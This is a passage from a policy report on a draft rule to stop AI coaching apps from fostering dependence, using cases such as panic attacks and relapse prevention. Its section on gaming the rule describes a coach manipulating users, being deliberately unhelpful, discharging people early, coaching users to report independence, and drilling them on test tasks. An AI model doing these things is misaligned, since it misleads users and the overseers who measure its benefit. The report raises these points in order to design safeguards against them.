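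Coaching is meant to influence people, so a rule can't forbid all influence. A workable compromise is for the coach to ask the user at the start what she wants, record her answer, and ask again after a break from coaching. If the two answers agree, there is little to worry about. If they differ, the coach should remind her of the first and ask what has changed. Her new answer should stand unless the coach talked her into it. This won't catch every case of manipulation, but it is better than relying on the approval of someone who has used the coach for a year without a break.

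### How a company could game the rule

The easiest way for a coach to avoid making people dependent is to be unhelpful, for example by answering every question with another question and calling this empowerment. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which direct feedback was far more likely than prompts to reflect to make students revise their work, and a mixture of the two worked best. A rule can guard against unhelpful coaching by requiring a lasting benefit clearly above zero from any coach that claims to teach people something, and by checking that the coach also helps people while they use it.

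A coach could also keep its session counts low by discharging people early, for example by telling every user after two weeks that she was ready. The company should therefore test everyone who started, including those who left or were discharged, on a date fixed in advance. Someone who stopped in week two and was panicking on trains again by week eight would then count against the coach.

Choosing easy users is harder to prevent. A random comparison group removes much of the advantage, because people who would have recovered anyway raise C as well as F. But a company could still turn away people like Tom, who improve slowly with any help, and advertise the results as if they applied to everyone. It should report whom it turned away, test the coach on the kinds of people it is sold to, and set the rules for excluding participants before they use the coach. Liu and colleagues' first experiment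 shows how a seemingly harmless exclusion can distort the result, although in that case it probably made the AI look worse.

If the test relies on questionnaires, a coach can teach users to say they are independent. It might end each session with "notice how you did that all by yourself", whoever had done the work. The best safeguard is to give people a task, such as answering a new set of messages, and have someone mark the replies without knowing who had the coach. For panic attacks, the task might be a train journey. The coach shouldn't see the tasks beforehand, or it could drill users on them. Some goals, such as feeling less lonely, can only be measured by asking users, so claims about them deserve less confidence.

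### A draft rule

The draft below is original to this report and combines therapists' duties with the evidence on AI help. No professional body, regulator or company has adopted it.

1. At the start, the coach and the user agree what she wants to achieve, whether she wants to be able to do it alone, and when they will review it.
2. At each review, the coach tells her plainly how far she has come and what she has managed by herself. If she has reached her goal, the coach says so and suggests stopping.
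3. If she wants to manage alone, the coach steps back as she improves. It lets her try first, helps with what she can't yet do, and suggests longer gaps between sessions.
4. The coach never discourages her from leaving or from turning to other people. If she uses it more while her progress stalls, the coach raises this with her.
5. In an emergency, the coach gives direct help and puts her in touch with people who can keep her safe. It doesn't step back or end the coaching until the danger has passed.
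6. If she is no better after a change of approach, or needs help the coach can't give, the coach tells her and helps her find it elsewhere. It stays available until the other help begins.
7. She may keep relying on the coach if she still wants to after a break, where a break is safe, and after seeing how she managed. The two of them review this on agreed dates. If she stops, she may come back.
8. Before release, the company compares people who have used the coach with people who haven't. It doesn't release a coach that leaves people less able to manage alone. It gives users notice and time to prepare before it withdraws the coach or changes it substantially.

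The first seven clauses could go into the model's written instructions, and overseers could use them to judge its replies. The last clause binds the company, because a coach can't test or withdraw itself.

For Ruth, the rule would probably mean a review after a few weeks. The coach would tell her that she had made her last six journeys without help, suggest a month's break, and leave her a short plan in case the panic returned. She could ignore the advice and book another session.

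To do all of this, the coach has to remember her between sessions by keeping a record of her goals, her progress and how often she uses it. That is sensitive information about her mental health, so she should be able to read and delete it, and the company shouldn't use it to sell her anything. Some people will refuse to let the coach keep a record. It can still ask them for a first attempt and respect their goodbyes, but it will have to rely on what they tell it about their progress.

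### Is the rule paternalistic?

An adult who wants an AI coach to write her messages might reasonably object to being given a lesson first. She doesn't have to justify using a calculator or paying an accountant. A coach that keeps asking whether she is ready to stop using it could also become as irritating as one that urges her to stay.

The draft answers most of this objection by letting Hannah choose the goal. If she says at the start that she just wants the messages written, the coach can write them without teaching her to do it herself. The duty to step back applies only when she has said she wants to manage alone. She can change her mind later, and the coach must not refuse to help her for her own good, but it has to tell her what it knows and offer a break.

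People who want to learn may also welcome some limits. Glessmer reports that among the chess students who could ask for help at any time, the largest group (40%) said they would choose "no tips" for future training. They had apparently noticed that readily available help was hard to resist. But the question was hypothetical, and the students had signed up to get better at chess, so the result supports offering a setting that withholds answers, not imposing it on everyone.

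The objection is stronger against the withdrawal test, which takes help away from people for weeks. To answer it, the company should get consent by recruiting volunteers, tell them when the break will come, and let anyone who is struggling have the coach back. People who end the break early would still count in the results, since their decision to return is useful information.

### What about people who will always need help?

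An AI coach might help Marek notice the early signs of another relapse. Under a rule that measured success only by how he did without the coach, the coach would count as a failure. The rule might even encourage a company to end support that was keeping him out of hospital.

For a goal like his, the coach should be judged mainly by A − C, the difference it makes while he has it. F must also be no lower than C, so the coach may leave him as vulnerable as he was before, but not more so. If this kind of help works only while he uses it, as spectacles do, a large reliance gap is not a fault, but it makes notice of a closure much more important.

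A full withdrawal test would be too dangerous for Marek. The company could learn something from testing people at lower risk, and could compare weekly with fortnightly contact among people like him, with a clinician ready to step in. It would still be quite unsure how he would cope if the service closed. The company should therefore make sure he also has a doctor or therapist who knows about the coach, and should not sell the coach as a replacement for either.

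But almost any company could claim that its users have a lasting need, because it could then count every long subscription as a success. The claim would be more credible if someone who doesn't earn money from the subscription assessed the need.

### What if there is nowhere else to go?

Referring Tom elsewhere does little for him if the nearest clinic has a nine-month waiting list. A therapist who can't help him could give his hour to somebody else, but an AI coach can see other clients without dropping him. The coach therefore has a weaker duty than a therapist to stop seeing Tom if he isn't improving, though an equally strong duty to tell him so.

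Here too, the coach has to be compared with Tom's alternative, which may be nine months without care. If C is very low, even a mediocre coach could do him some good. But like his therapist, the coach should stop offering what hasn't worked and concentrate on keeping him safe until the clinic can take him.

A company could also use the shortage as an excuse to keep users, since someone with nowhere else to go is likely to keep paying. Fixed review dates would make that harder. At each review, the coach should ask whether Tom has heard from the clinic and look again for other services, including ones that weren't taking patients last time. If he gets a place, the coach should help him prepare for the first appointment and shouldn't suggest that he keep his subscription just in case.
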